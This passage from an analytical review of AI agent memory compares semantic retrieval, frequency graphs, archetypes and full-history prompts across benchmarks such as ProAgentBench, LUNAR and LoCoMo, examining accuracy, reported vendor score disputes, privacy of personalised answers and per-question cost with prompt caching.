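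Mem0 was right about the counting, since those questions have almost no reference answers, and Zep now leaves them out too. Zep's complaints about the set-up are specific enough to take seriously. The first two issues could have lowered Zep's accuracy, while the third would affect only its speed. Neither company is well placed to judge how much the set-up affected the results.

Mem0 and Zep still disagree about which system scores higher on LoCoMo. On its comparison page, Mem0 reports 91.6% for its own system and between 80% and 83% for Zep, while acknowledging the dispute over methods. In *Agent memory built for production*, Zep reports 94.7% for its own system and 91.6% for Mem0, and says that both had the same judge and the same instructions for the answering model. Zep's figure is above 93.6%, the audit's maximum possible score for a perfectly truthful system.

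Letta's founders created MemGPT, an earlier memory system. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) calls Mem0's published score for MemGPT puzzling, because Letta's researchers could not find a way to load LoCoMo's conversations into MemGPT without major changes to the code. Letta says Mem0 did not respond when asked how it had loaded them. Letta then put the conversations into ordinary files, gave an agent tools to search them, and reported a score of 74.0%, higher than the 68.5% Mem0 had reported for its graph version. Letta sells a competing product, so its result needs an independent check, as the others do.

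## Which of the three does best on the same users?

Tang and colleagues tested semantic retrieval, a frequency graph and archetypes on the same people's office logs. The frequency graph was best at predicting which kind of help a user wanted. It was about as good as semantic retrieval at deciding when to offer help, and worse than both other methods at guessing what the user would ask. Its advantage probably comes from the frequencies it adds to the prompt, which a plain table could provide just as well.

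### How ProAgentBench works

ProAgentBench, a test by Tang and colleagues, uses 28,528 events that they recorded over a month. According to the notes they published with the data, the events come from 17 participants, about 1,700 each on average, and mostly from Chinese Windows desktops.

At each test moment, the agent decides whether the user needs help. If so, it predicts which of 16 kinds of help the user needs and the request itself. The ordinary prompt contains the last five minutes of activity, the current application, the window title, the time, and either a screenshot or the text extracted from one.

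To this prompt, semantic retrieval adds five similar past events, the frequency graph adds a sentence of percentages, and clustering adds five archetypes.

Tang and colleagues split the logs by time, building the memory from earlier events and testing it on later ones. They chose test moments when the user needed no help to resemble those when the user needed it. This removes easy cases, such as idle periods, and makes the test harder than ordinary use.

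### Scores for the three methods

Tang and colleagues report that the graph raised accuracy at judging when to help from 53.7% to 60.1%, while retrieval raised it to 55.0%. They describe the graph's gain of 6.4 percentage points as an 11.8% improvement, which is a relative figure. Accuracy on the kind of help rose from 31.2% to 39.6% with the graph and to 33.2% with retrieval. The F1 for timing rose from 0.675 to 0.716 with the graph and to 0.681 with retrieval.

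The summary gives no figures for clustering. Tang and colleagues plotted the scores of all six models in charts, clustering included, but printed exact memory scores for only three. They ran each of the three with screen text and again with screenshots, which makes six comparisons. The averages are:

| Memory | When to help, accuracy | When to help, F1 | Kind of help, accuracy | Similarity to the real request |
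|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 0.667 | 34.7% | 0.281 |
| Semantic retrieval | 58.7% | 0.700 | 32.9% | 0.435 |
| Frequency graph | 59.7% | 0.718 | 40.4% | 0.346 |
| Archetypes | 53.4% | 0.677 | 27.1% | 0.436 |

The graph's advantage is clearest in predicting the kind of help. It beat every other method in all six comparisons, while retrieval and archetypes both did worse than no memory in all six. Information lookup makes up 35.1% of the requests in the logs. If the test has the same mix, an agent that always guessed "lookup" would score about 35%, and only the graph clearly beats that score.

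The ranking changes when the agent has to predict the request itself. Past events and archetypes describe topics, such as invoices or a particular program, which help a model guess the user's words, while the graph supplies only the names of categories. Embedding similarity is a weak measure of whether an offer would be useful, but an agent that has to draft a specific suggestion may well need more than frequencies.

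For timing, the graph's average lead over retrieval is only one point, and it depends on the model and the input:

| Model and input | None | Retrieval | Graph | Archetypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text | 54.9% | 54.3% | 65.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, screenshots | 52.5% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, text | 53.0% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, screenshots | 50.6% | 55.7% | 63.9% | 53.4% |
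| Qwen3-VL-8B, text | 51.7% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, screenshots | 51.7% | 65.9% | 54.2% | 52.2% |

The graph came first four times and retrieval twice, though retrieval has the highest single score. It is hard to explain why replacing text with screenshots raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 13 points with retrieval but lowered it by almost four with the graph. Qwen3-VL-8B without memory has identical scores for text and screenshots on all six measures, so these may not be separate results. The table has no margins of error, and with only 17 participants, one or two unusual people could easily change the order.

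A better model can matter as much as memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.4% without memory, higher than 15 of the 18 results with memory in the table.

### Where the 53.7% comes from

The summary's baseline of 53.7% is the average of GPT-4o-mini's two scores, 54.9% with text and 52.5% with screenshots. It is not the average of the six models, which is 56.8% on text without memory. The summary's figures for F1 and for accuracy on the kind of help are also averages of GPT-4o-mini's text and screenshot scores.

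The graph's three summary figures match the average of GPT-4o-mini with text and Qwen3-VL-8B with screenshots, not the results of GPT-4o-mini alone. Retrieval's three figures match the average of GPT-4o-mini with text and Qwen3-VL-Plus with screenshots. The most likely explanation is that someone averaged the wrong rows.

The error makes retrieval look much weaker than it was. When GPT-4o-mini is compared only with itself, retrieval raises its timing accuracy from 53.7% to 60.8%, not 55.0%, and the graph raises it to about 64%. Retrieval therefore provides about two-thirds of the graph's gain. For the kind of help, retrieval does worse than the summary implies. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy falls from 31.2% to about 29% with retrieval and rises to 39.0% with the graph.

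### How often the agent stays silent

The accuracy, precision and recall in most rows are consistent with each other only if the user needed help in half of the test moments. In that case, an agent that always offered help would get an F1 of 0.667, the same as the average without memory. The knowledge graph's 0.718 is only 0.051 higher.

On such a test, accuracy is the average of two rates: recall, and the share of unneeded moments in which the agent stays silent. The second rate is therefore

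silence rate = 2 × accuracy − recall

Without memory, the models averaged 52.4% accuracy and 95.4% recall, so they stayed silent only about 9% of the time when the user needed no help. Adding archetypes left that rate unchanged. Retrieval and the graph raised it to a little over 20%.

That is a real improvement, but the assistant would still be irritating. If the agent did the same with the invented worker, it would interrupt about 30 of the 37 events that ended without a request. Ordinary moments may be easier to judge than those in the test, which Tang and colleagues chose for their difficulty.

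The graph's highest F1, 0.768 from Qwen3-VL-Plus with screenshots, needs particular caution. Its precision of 62.5%, recall of 99.7% and accuracy of 63.9% are consistent only if the user needed help in about 60% of the moments. Perhaps some answers were not scored. At that rate, always offering help would give an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of 0.75, so the graph's result is only slightly better.

### Longer prompts, step-by-step reasoning and training

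Tang and colleagues also varied how much recent activity the prompt contained, from 10 seconds to 10 minutes. Longer prompts gradually improved the F1 for timing. They also improved predictions of the kind of help, but these gains became small after five minutes, so the main test uses five minutes of activity.

These experiments cover only the user's immediate context. Ten minutes of activity contains, on average, about ten of a participant's roughly 1,700 events. Tang and colleagues also looked for screenshots related to each request, but only in the preceding ten minutes, so neither experiment could detect a weekly habit.

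None of the conditions puts a user's whole log into the prompt, so the results can't show whether any of the three methods is better than giving the model everything. At 30 tokens per event, the average participant's log would take up about 50,000 tokens, which would easily fit in a current model's context window.

Asking the models to reason step by step slowed them down and often made them less accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.0%. In one case, a user was browsing several tabs and needed nothing. The model answered correctly without step-by-step reasoning, but with it, the model said in its output that the user might have "information overload" and offered help. Reasoning took Qwen3-VL-Plus about 22 seconds and two other models 13 to 14 seconds. Responses took less than two seconds with any of the three memories, so speed gives little reason to prefer one.

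Training the model had a larger effect than memory. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 741 examples from real logs or on the same number of examples written by a language model:

| | No training | Artificial examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, when to help | 57.3% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, kind of help | 32.3% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, when to help | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% |
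| Qwen3-VL-8B, kind of help | 35.3% | 36.2% | 41.8% |

Training on real examples improved Llama's timing more than three times as much as training on artificial ones. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, still reached 71.2% with real examples. Most of the benefit came from learning when not to interrupt. Llama's recall barely changed, while its silence rate rose from about 29% to about 60%.

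Tang and colleagues trained two models, but only one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, is among the three with exact memory scores. Training on real examples gave it better timing than the graph did, with either text or screenshots, but retrieval with screenshots did better still, at 65.9%. The training examples came from a range of people, so knowing when people generally want help may be at least as useful as this graph's record of where they asked for it.

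### Graph structure or counting?

The model in this test receives only a sentence listing rates, not a graph. Five retrieved events can't provide those rates reliably, and archetypes don't contain them.

The worker's log shows how much an agent can gain from such counts. A program with no language model could offer help in any application where the worker has asked for it more than half the time. It would then offer help only in the code editor, and would be right about 12 editor events, 24 browser events and 5 spreadsheet events, or 41 out of 60 (68%). A program that never offered help would be right 62% of the time.

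To predict the kind of help, the program could always guess the most common kind in the current application: coding in the editor, lookup in the browser and data analysis in the spreadsheet. That would be right for 18 of the 23 requests (78%), while guessing coding everywhere would be right for 9 (39%). Both scores are too favourable because the program is tested on the same events it counted. In the real logs, browsers account for 63% of the events in which people used an AI assistant, so knowing the application helps much less. Still, the largest gain in this example is in predicting the kind of help, as it was for the graph in the real test.

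The graph also had the advantage that its percentages use the names of the categories the model has to choose from, such as "Code Programming". According to Tang and colleagues, each retrieved event appears in the prompt as an application name, a window title and a short description. If the prompt gave no other details of these events, the model had to infer the category of each past request. This could help explain why retrieval made the model less accurate at predicting the kind of help, while making the predicted request more similar to the real one.

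### Testing the counts without a graph

A control could store the same frequencies in a plain table, with one row for each application and keyword. According to the published formulas, this would put the same sentence into the prompt. Any difference in the score would come from randomness in the model's answers, unless the software does something the formulas leave out. The results therefore support giving an agent frequencies, but they don't show that it needs a graph.

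Researchers could test the graph structure itself by adding the transitions between applications to the prompt and checking whether the agent does better than with the table alone. The graph records these transitions, but the prompt apparently doesn't include them.

In a fairer comparison, a program could retrieve the 50 most similar events instead of five, count how many ended in a request and of which kind, and give the model the totals. If retrieval then did as well as the graph, the important difference would be whether the model gets counts of events or examples of them.

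The graph's rates may not be personal, because the printed formulas don't limit the counts to one user. If the counts covered everyone, the graph had far more data than each user's retrieval store, and its rates described the whole group. As a further control, researchers could give each participant someone else's table of rates. If the scores stayed the same, the graph would be helping the agent predict what computer users in general want, which is useful but isn't memory of a particular user's habits.

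No later study appears to have compared all three methods on the same users. Zhang and colleagues use behaviour logs to compare the full history, a hand-picked relevant part of it, retrieval of raw records and Mem0's extracted facts. They do not test a graph or archetypes. *ProMemAgent* (2026), a study of agents that offer help unasked, compares complete systems such as Mem0 and MemOS. These systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of how each one organises the record.

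### Graphs and flat memory in other tests

Several studies compare graphs with flat memory, which stores unconnected entries. Most of their tests use conversations and questions about facts, so the results are better evidence about fact graphs than about frequency graphs.

The closest to a record of habits is a test by Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *HGP*, based on PAL-Set, a benchmark with logs of users' activities and their past conversations. The agent has to choose the response that best suits the user. Zhou and colleagues sort what they store into events, lasting facts about the user, and rules of behaviour. They then compared three ways of storing it:

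| Storage | Score for choosing a suitable response |
|---|---|
| One flat store | 25.15 |
| Separate flat stores for each type | 33.66 |
| Separate graphs for each type | 35.58 |

Sorting the entries accounts for 8.5 of the 10.4 points gained, and connecting them accounts for the other 1.9. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by keeping events, preferences and routines separate, without building a graph.

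*GAAMA* (Paul, Sharma and Sareen, 2026) reports a similar result on LoCoMo's conversations. Its system stores the original messages, facts extracted from them, topics, and general conclusions about the user. It ranks these entries by combining similarity with personalised PageRank. This method starts from the entries most similar to the question and repeatedly passes part of their score along the graph's edges, so an entry connected to several good matches moves up.

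Plain retrieval of messages scored 74.9%. Searching the richer memory by similarity alone scored 77.8%, and adding the graph ranking raised this to 79.1%. Better content therefore added 2.9 points and the new ranking added 1.3. The graph can't be credited with all 1.3 points, because the full version also ranked uncertain facts lower. The gain from ranking is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.3 points on the questions both versions answered. It was largest for questions about time, at 3.2 points.

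Paul and colleagues also replaced their facts, topics and conclusions with a graph of triples, which scored 76.1%. Only 3.4% of the triples that reached the prompt had a date, compared with 52.4% of the facts, and accuracy on questions about time fell by 12.6 points. The speakers became hubs with up to 336 connections in one conversation, so following edges through them did little to identify the right memory. A user graph has the same problem if it connects every event to the user.

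In another test, a graph did worse than plain retrieval of messages. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) compared the two on 500 LongMemEval questions, using a graph of people, things, preferences and events. An LLM judge accepted 45.4% of the answers based on the graph and 53.6% of those based on the messages. F1, measured by shared words, was 0.417 for the graph and 0.468 for the messages, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

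The largest drop, from 91.1% to 60.7%, was on questions about something the assistant had said, where the exact wording often matters. On questions about the user's preferences, the score fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, but there were only 30 of them. The graph scored higher only on questions about time, with 29.3% against 27.8%, a difference of two out of 133 questions. Rusu and colleagues used one small model to extract the graph and caution that their results describe this particular method. The flat memory kept the original messages and the graph didn't, so the comparison measures the effect of losing the original wording as well as the effect of structure.

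Such details also affected the result of Hu and colleagues' comparison, where the graph did better with full conversations and worse with stored descriptions. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) also highlights this reversal. The graph's lead also depended on the models. When Hu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for both extraction and answering, the graph's lead with full conversations on the shorter LongMemEval test shrank from 13 points to less than one (62.0% against 61.4%).

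Some evidence also suggests that connections can help. In *H-Mem* (2026), removing the graph from a larger memory system lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 87.9%. The graph held entries for people and things as well as the edges between them, so losing the edges may explain only part of the drop. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a memory for conversations and images. Adding entries for people and things, with edges to every fact that mentions them, improved the average score by 5.48%. The edges accounted for most of that gain (4.78%).

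Those edges bring together observations of the same thing from different sessions. An agent needs to group observations this way before it can count a habit, but a database can also do it by filtering on a shared label. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, argues that the useful question is whether operations on a graph make memory more reliable than simpler text retrieval does. For habits, graphs should also be compared with a table of counts.

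*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for organising records in advance. On tasks that included counting, following changes of state and making recommendations, models that organised their own memory scored higher than those that relied on retrieval. The result doesn't show that graphs are the best way to organise records.

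## Does memory beat putting the whole history in the prompt?

Memory usually doesn't beat the full history if the history fits in the context window and the model is strong. In most tests on behaviour logs and conversations, models answered better with the full history than with semantic retrieval or Mem0's extracted facts. A few memory systems from 2026 do better than the full history on conversations. A curated context, containing only the records relevant to the question, does better on both conversations and behaviour logs. Memory is also cheaper once a user has asked enough questions.

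### Twelve weeks of everyday behaviour

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison on behaviour logs with LUNAR, their August 2026 test. It has 150 synthetic users and 143,008 records. A language model wrote the records, guided by the demographics and anonymised logs of real people, and the team then removed the real records. The timing of the synthetic users' actions matched that of real users more closely than in two other synthetic datasets.

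Each user asks two questions. In one example, a user asks for boarding advice at 6:42 a.m., two hours before a domestic flight. The log contains the flight booking, a purchase of sunscreen spray at the airport and a night in a child-themed hotel room. A good answer would mention the limit on aerosols, give advice on travelling with children and tell the user to go through security now.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scored the answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means a generic answer that would suit anyone. An answer that mentions the user's data but gives everyone the same advice gets 3, and one that combines several pieces of evidence to work out an unstated need gets 5. Zhang and colleagues tested 19 models under four main conditions, and also without any history:

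- The full-history prompt contains all of a user's records, about 950 on average.
- The curated context contains only the records known to matter for the question.
- Semantic retrieval supplies the 30 raw records closest in meaning to the question.
- Mem0 supplies 50 extracted facts.

| Model | No history | Full history | Curated context | Retrieval of raw records | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
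| Gemini Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.41 | 2.06 | 1.87 |
| Average of all 19 | 2.16 | 3.05 | 3.44 | 2.76 | 2.55 |

The full history beat retrieval with 16 of the 19 models, all except the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion weights. The smallest did no better with the full history than with none, so it apparently couldn't find anything useful in 950 records, though it could use some of the 30 that a search had picked. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights scored 2.42 with the full history, while the one with 8 billion scored 2.56.

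Retrieval may trail so far behind partly because useful records don't always resemble the question. The boarding question has little in common with a record of a hotel room or a bottle of sunscreen, so a search by meaning would probably miss both. The search also returns only thirty records, about 3% of the log, and returning more might close some of the gap.

Every model scored higher with curated context than with the full history, by 0.12 points for Gemini Flash and by as much as 0.70 for Qwen3-32B. Even the best models therefore do worse when they have to find the relevant records among hundreds of others. But the curated scores are an upper limit, and nobody could use this method in practice. Zhang and colleagues wrote the scoring guide for each question from the same records, so the model received exactly the evidence that the judge checked for.

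### Evidence from several parts of life

In LUNAR, 188 of the 300 questions need records from at least two of its four domains, such as housing and travel. To test how much combining domains matters, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the relevant records from every domain, and then from only one. Kimi-K2.6's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11, and Qwen3-0.6B's from 2.32 to 1.93.

When given all the evidence, Kimi-K2.6 scored higher on questions that need several domains than on those that need only one (4.14 against 3.96). Qwen3-0.6B scored lower on them (2.32 against 2.56), so the extra domains seem to have lowered its score.

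In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested models on 58 questions, adding four relevant records to the prompt one at a time. Every model improved as it received more records, though Qwen3-0.6B barely did. The strongest models gained most from the first record and less from each later one.

This is a problem for semantic retrieval, because near-identical records have near-identical embeddings. A search about a flight could easily return thirty travel records and nothing about the hotel. Judging by Kimi-K2.6's results, that would lower a strong model's score by about a point. The full-history prompt avoids the problem because it includes every record.

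### Personal answers that feel intrusive

The judge also scored the full-history answers for privacy, from 1 (extremely offensive) to 5 (no offence). Answers lost the most points for labelling the user, as in "You frequently travel alone". They also lost points for listing the user's movements at length and for lecturing the user, unasked, about past choices.

Models that personalised more tended to do worse on privacy. Of the 19 models, ten scored above 3 for personalisation. Six of those also scored above 3 for privacy, including Kimi-K2.6, and four scored below 3, including Gemini Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Kimi-K2.6 personalised its answers nearly as well as Gemini Flash, so a model can evidently use a detailed log without reciting it. A stricter prompt might also have raised the privacy scores, since Zhang and colleagues told the models to cite amounts, places and times when these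 were directly relevant to the question.

The privacy result is less certain than the others. People reviewed 40 answers and agreed with the judge's ranking 71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also measured privacy only with the full history, so their results don't show whether a smaller memory leads to more tactful answers. The score covers only the wording of an answer. With a full-history prompt, the company running the model receives every record with every question, even if the reply is discreet.

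### Real shoppers

LUNAR's users are synthetic, but *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the review histories of real Amazon customers. It compares putting the full history in the prompt with five memory methods on four tasks, including predicting a user's star rating for a product and ranking products by likely interest. The table shows the average error, in stars, in predicting book ratings, so lower is better.

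| Method | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.330 | 0.670 | 0.401 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 0.337 | 0.371 | 0.390 |
| MemoryBank (a profile that the system keeps updating) | 0.356 | 0.412 | 0.378 |
| Summaries, a method from the LoCoMo paper | 0.360 | 0.399 | 0.374 |
| Mem0 | 0.419 | 0.491 | 0.464 |
| ReadAgent (condensed text with lookups) | 0.431 | 0.476 | 0.479 |

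GPT-5 did best with the full history, while Claude 4 Sonnet did worse with it than with any of the memory methods. Zhang, Wei and colleagues explain GPT-5's result by pointing out that the evidence for a rating consists of many weak hints spread over years of reviews, which a strong model can add up if it has all of them. The evidence for a user's habit is spread over a log in much the same way.

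In ranking, by contrast, memory was better than the full history at putting the right book first in 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five memory methods, though no method was best at everything.

More history can also make predictions worse. When GPT-5 predicted users' ratings of home and kitchen products without any history, its error was about 0.43. Giving it the same users' reviews of electronics lowered the error to about 0.30, but adding their reviews of books and personal care products raised it to 0.35. Newer models have replaced all three models in the table, and they may be better at ignoring irrelevant history.

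### Extracted facts against whole conversations

Conversations give the full history a larger lead, at least over a cheaply built memory. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared Mem0 with full-history prompts on three tests. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in both cases. They also gave the full history to an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge accepted:

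| Test | Average history, in tokens | Mem0, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| LongMemEval | 101,600 | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 23,000 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

One error concerned a habit. A user said they went to yoga twice a week and later said three times. Mem0 retrieved only the earlier fact and the model answered "twice", while the model with the full history answered correctly. In another case, Mem0 had reduced two museum visits to an interest in "art-themed day trips", omitting the dates needed to answer the question.

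The gap is smallest on PersonaMem-v2, the test of preferences. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit suggest that preferences and other lasting traits fit into short statements better than dates and passing details do.

These results are a weak basis for judging memory in general. The study tested only one memory system, which used GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, to extract the facts with little reasoning. The LoCoMo scores also include questions that most researchers leave out, so they aren't comparable with most published scores.

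*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap on LongMemEval. With Qwen3.5-27B, Mem0 scored 76.8% and the full history 83.2%. The whole difference comes from 56 questions about something the assistant had said, of which Mem0 got only 14% right. On the other 444 questions, Mem0 scored 84.7% and the full history 81.3%, calculated from the published figures. An agent that tracks a user's habits has little need to recall what the assistant said, so extracted facts may suit it better than the overall score suggests.

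On LoCoMo, however, Mem0 scored 62.9%, while putting the full history in the prompt scored 81.7%. To find out where the loss occurred, Huang and colleagues skipped the search and gave the model everything Mem0 had stored. The score rose only to 63.4%. Mem0 had already lost most of the missing information when it wrote the facts, so a better search could not have recovered it.

### Memory systems that beat the full history

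Huang and colleagues' system, ContextFact, scored higher than the full history on both tests, with 86.5% against 81.7% on LoCoMo and 91.0% against 83.2% on LongMemEval. It also used fewer than 3,000 tokens per question, while the full history took about 20,000 on LoCoMo and 104,000 on LongMemEval.

ContextFact stores each fact with the context needed to understand it, such as the reason for a decision or its outcome, even if the user mentioned these at different points in the conversation. It also keeps an entry for each person, project or object, with links to the facts about it. For each question, it retrieves facts and entries, and follows the links once to find related facts.

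Much of ContextFact's advantage comes from dates. Before it extracts anything, ordinary software adds the calendar date to phrases such as "last Tuesday". On LoCoMo, ContextFact answered 74 more questions correctly than the full history did, and 72 of those were questions about time. Gains and losses on the other questions almost cancelled out. With another model, GPT-4.1-mini, questions about time account for 31 of the 50 extra correct answers. A fairer test would add the same dates to the full-history prompt. If that closed most of the gap, a developer could get most of the benefit without a memory system.

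Other recent systems score close to the full history but don't beat it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes StateMem, which scored 65.6% on LongMemEval, against 66.6% for the full history. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports 47.7% for its system and 52.2% for the full history, which used 110 times as many input tokens per question. That ratio excludes the tokens needed to build the memory.

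### How well models use very long prompts

The value of a full-history prompt depends heavily on the model that reads it. These are the scores on LongMemEval from the four studies:

| Study | Answering model | Full history | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2 | not tested |
| *ZenBrain* | GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 47.7 (ZenBrain) |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | 65.6 (StateMem) |
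| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | 49.0 (Mem0) |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 83.2 | 91.0 (ContextFact) |

All five models received histories of about 100,000 tokens, yet their scores differ by up to 35 points. Some of that difference comes from the judges and instructions used. But one study tested GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini with the same judge, and the gap between them grew from 11 points on LoCoMo's short histories to 34 on LongMemEval's long ones. A model that accepts 100,000 tokens can't necessarily find what it needs in them. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit cite research from 2024 in which models often missed information in the middle of a long prompt.

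Better models still benefit from a shorter prompt. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B only the complete sessions that contained the evidence, instead of the full history, its score rose from 81.7% to 87.2% on LoCoMo and from 83.2% to 92.6% on LongMemEval. The largest gain on LongMemEval was for questions about the user's preferences, from 70% to 90%, but there were only 30 of those.

ContextFact scored within two points of the curated sessions on both tests. The best memory systems are therefore close to the limit of what selecting the right sessions could achieve with this model.

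Stronger models may need less help from a memory system, but LoCoMo can no longer be used to test this. With ContextFact's memory, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.6% and 94.0%, about the highest score a truthful system could get given the errors in the answer key.

### What each question costs

Prompt caching makes it cheaper to send the same history with every question. If a new request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier work on that text. OpenAI and Anthropic take 90% off the price of the repeated part.

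Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the total for a history of about 101,600 tokens. Building the memory costs $0.0435, and each question then costs $0.0013. With the full history, their cost model puts the first question at $0.0265 and each later one at about $0.0036. About $0.0025 of that pays for the repeated history at a tenth of the normal price, and most of the rest pays for the answer, which gets no discount. For N questions, the totals are

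memory = $0.0435 + $0.0013 × N

full history = $0.0265 + $0.0036 × (N − 1)

The last column below shows what the full history would cost without caching, at $0.0265 for every question.

| Questions | Mem0 | Full history, cached | Full history, not cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045 | $0.027 | $0.027 |
| 5 | $0.050 | $0.041 | $0.133 |
| 10 | $0.057 | $0.059 | $0.265 |
| 20 | $0.070 | $0.095 | $0.530 |

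Memory becomes cheaper at about the tenth question. In the experiment, a full-history question cost $0.0293 on average, slightly more than in the model. If the first question costs that much and later ones still cost $0.0036, memory becomes cheaper at the eighth. The length of the history makes little difference, because a longer history costs more both to extract facts from and to reread. The break-even point is 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and nine for one of 500,000.

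The break-even point doesn't account for wrong answers. On LongMemEval, 49.0% of answers were correct with Mem0 and 82.4% with the full history. After 20 questions, each correct answer has therefore cost about $0.0071 with Mem0 and $0.0057 with the full history. Mem0 becomes cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions. A more accurate memory system would reach that point sooner if it cost no more to build.

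An agent that watches for chances to help makes far more calls than one that waits for questions. At the rate of activity in Tang and colleagues' logs, an agent that decided whether to act after each event would make up to 456 decisions in an eight-hour day. At the prices above, those would cost about $1.66 with the cached full history and $0.64 with Mem0. The difference of about a dollar a day is small for one user, but it could reach about $1 million a day for a company with a million users.

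### When the cached text expires

Providers keep cached text only for a limited time. If it expires between visits, the first question of each visit costs the full $0.0265 again. Ten questions split evenly between two visits would cost about $0.082 with the full history and $0.057 with Mem0. If the user asks only one question per visit, memory is cheaper from the second question onwards. An assistant that someone consults once or twice a day is probably closer to this case than to ten questions in a row.

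Editing the history has a similar effect. The discount applies only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one. If the user deletes a record from March, everything after it costs full price the next time. Adding new events keeps the discount on earlier records, as long as the software puts the events at the end of the log and the user's question after them.

Memory has running costs too. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit build their memory once, before the first question, but a real system would have to keep extracting facts from new sessions. At their prices, extraction costs about $0.43 per million tokens of new text, compared with $0.25 for reading the same text once at full price. They also leave out the cost of hosting the database.

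### When the history outgrows the window

A large enough history won't fit in the prompt. An office worker's log can become too long within months, and phone data can grow even faster. *MobileMem* (2026), a benchmark built on a simulated year of phone use, includes a version with screenshots and photos in which a user's history can exceed two million tokens.

Rereading the history becomes expensive long before that. At the same prices, a question about a million-token history would cost about $0.25 the first time and nearly $0.03 for each later question, roughly twenty times as much as a question to Mem0.

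The simplest response is to drop the oldest text, but this removes the evidence an agent needs to recognise a slow habit. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) tested this option as one of five memory strategies, keeping only the last 16 turns of a conversation. On 200 LoCoMo questions about much earlier sessions, recall was zero because the agent never had the relevant session available. With semantic retrieval, recall was 0.573.

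Cherif's "in-context" version includes only 16 turns of the history. Cherif didn't test a prompt containing a whole LoCoMo conversation, although one would have fitted easily into a current model's window. The study is therefore evidence against discarding old text, but it doesn't show whether retrieval beats including the full history.

Cherif's results for graphs and summaries are hard to believe. Recall on LoCoMo was 0.001 for a graph of names and 0.005 for summaries. Each conversation has 19 to 28 sessions. Five turns picked at random from 24 equally long sessions would include one from a particular session about 19% of the time, so both methods did far worse than chance. Cherif attributes the graph's score to poor name extraction and the summaries' score to compression, but neither explains such low recall. A ranking that always favoured certain sessions, or a software fault, seems more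 likely.

Even when retrieval found the right session, the answers were often poor. The average F1 on LoCoMo, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, was 0.112. Cherif attributes part of the weakness to the use of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to run on a single graphics card.

### No user graphs or archetypes

ProAgentBench tests a user graph and archetypes, but doesn't compare them with using the full history. LUNAR and the cost study test neither. ContextFact's entries for people and things resemble a fact graph, and MemoryBank's profile is something like a single archetype, but neither is designed to record how often a user does something.

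A frequency graph would probably be cheaper than the full history from the first question, because it costs almost nothing to build from labelled events and adds only a sentence or two to the prompt.

Accuracy is harder to predict. The full log shows what the worker was doing each time, which the graph leaves out. But a model given the log would have to count the events itself, and the one in Yang and colleagues' test made mistakes with long lists.

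Researchers could settle this question cheaply with ProAgentBench's data. Having an agent make a decision at every recorded event, with the user's whole log in the prompt, would cost less than $100 at GPT-5-mini's cached price.

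## Does combining the methods help?

Combining memories usually helps a little. The best evidence is for giving an agent both specific past events and general descriptions of the user. Each kind of memory can supply something the others lose. Semantic retrieval returns real events but not how often they happen, a frequency graph records how often they happen but loses the user's wording, and archetypes describe a habit but tend to leave out the exceptions. MemWeaver, O-Mem, CreaMem and HGP each join several kinds of record, but none gives the model a frequency, so the combination that would probably suit habits best, one that includes frequencies, is still untested.

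### A translation on Friday afternoon

Suppose it is three o'clock on a Friday and the invented worker opens a French report in the browser. An agent with all three memories could add the following to its prompt:

| Memory | Text in the prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Translation in 2 of 30 browser events, both on Friday afternoons | How often the worker wants this, and how much evidence there is |
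| Past episode | Last Friday, 14:50: translated weekly_report_fr.pdf into English and kept the table unchanged | What exactly to offer |
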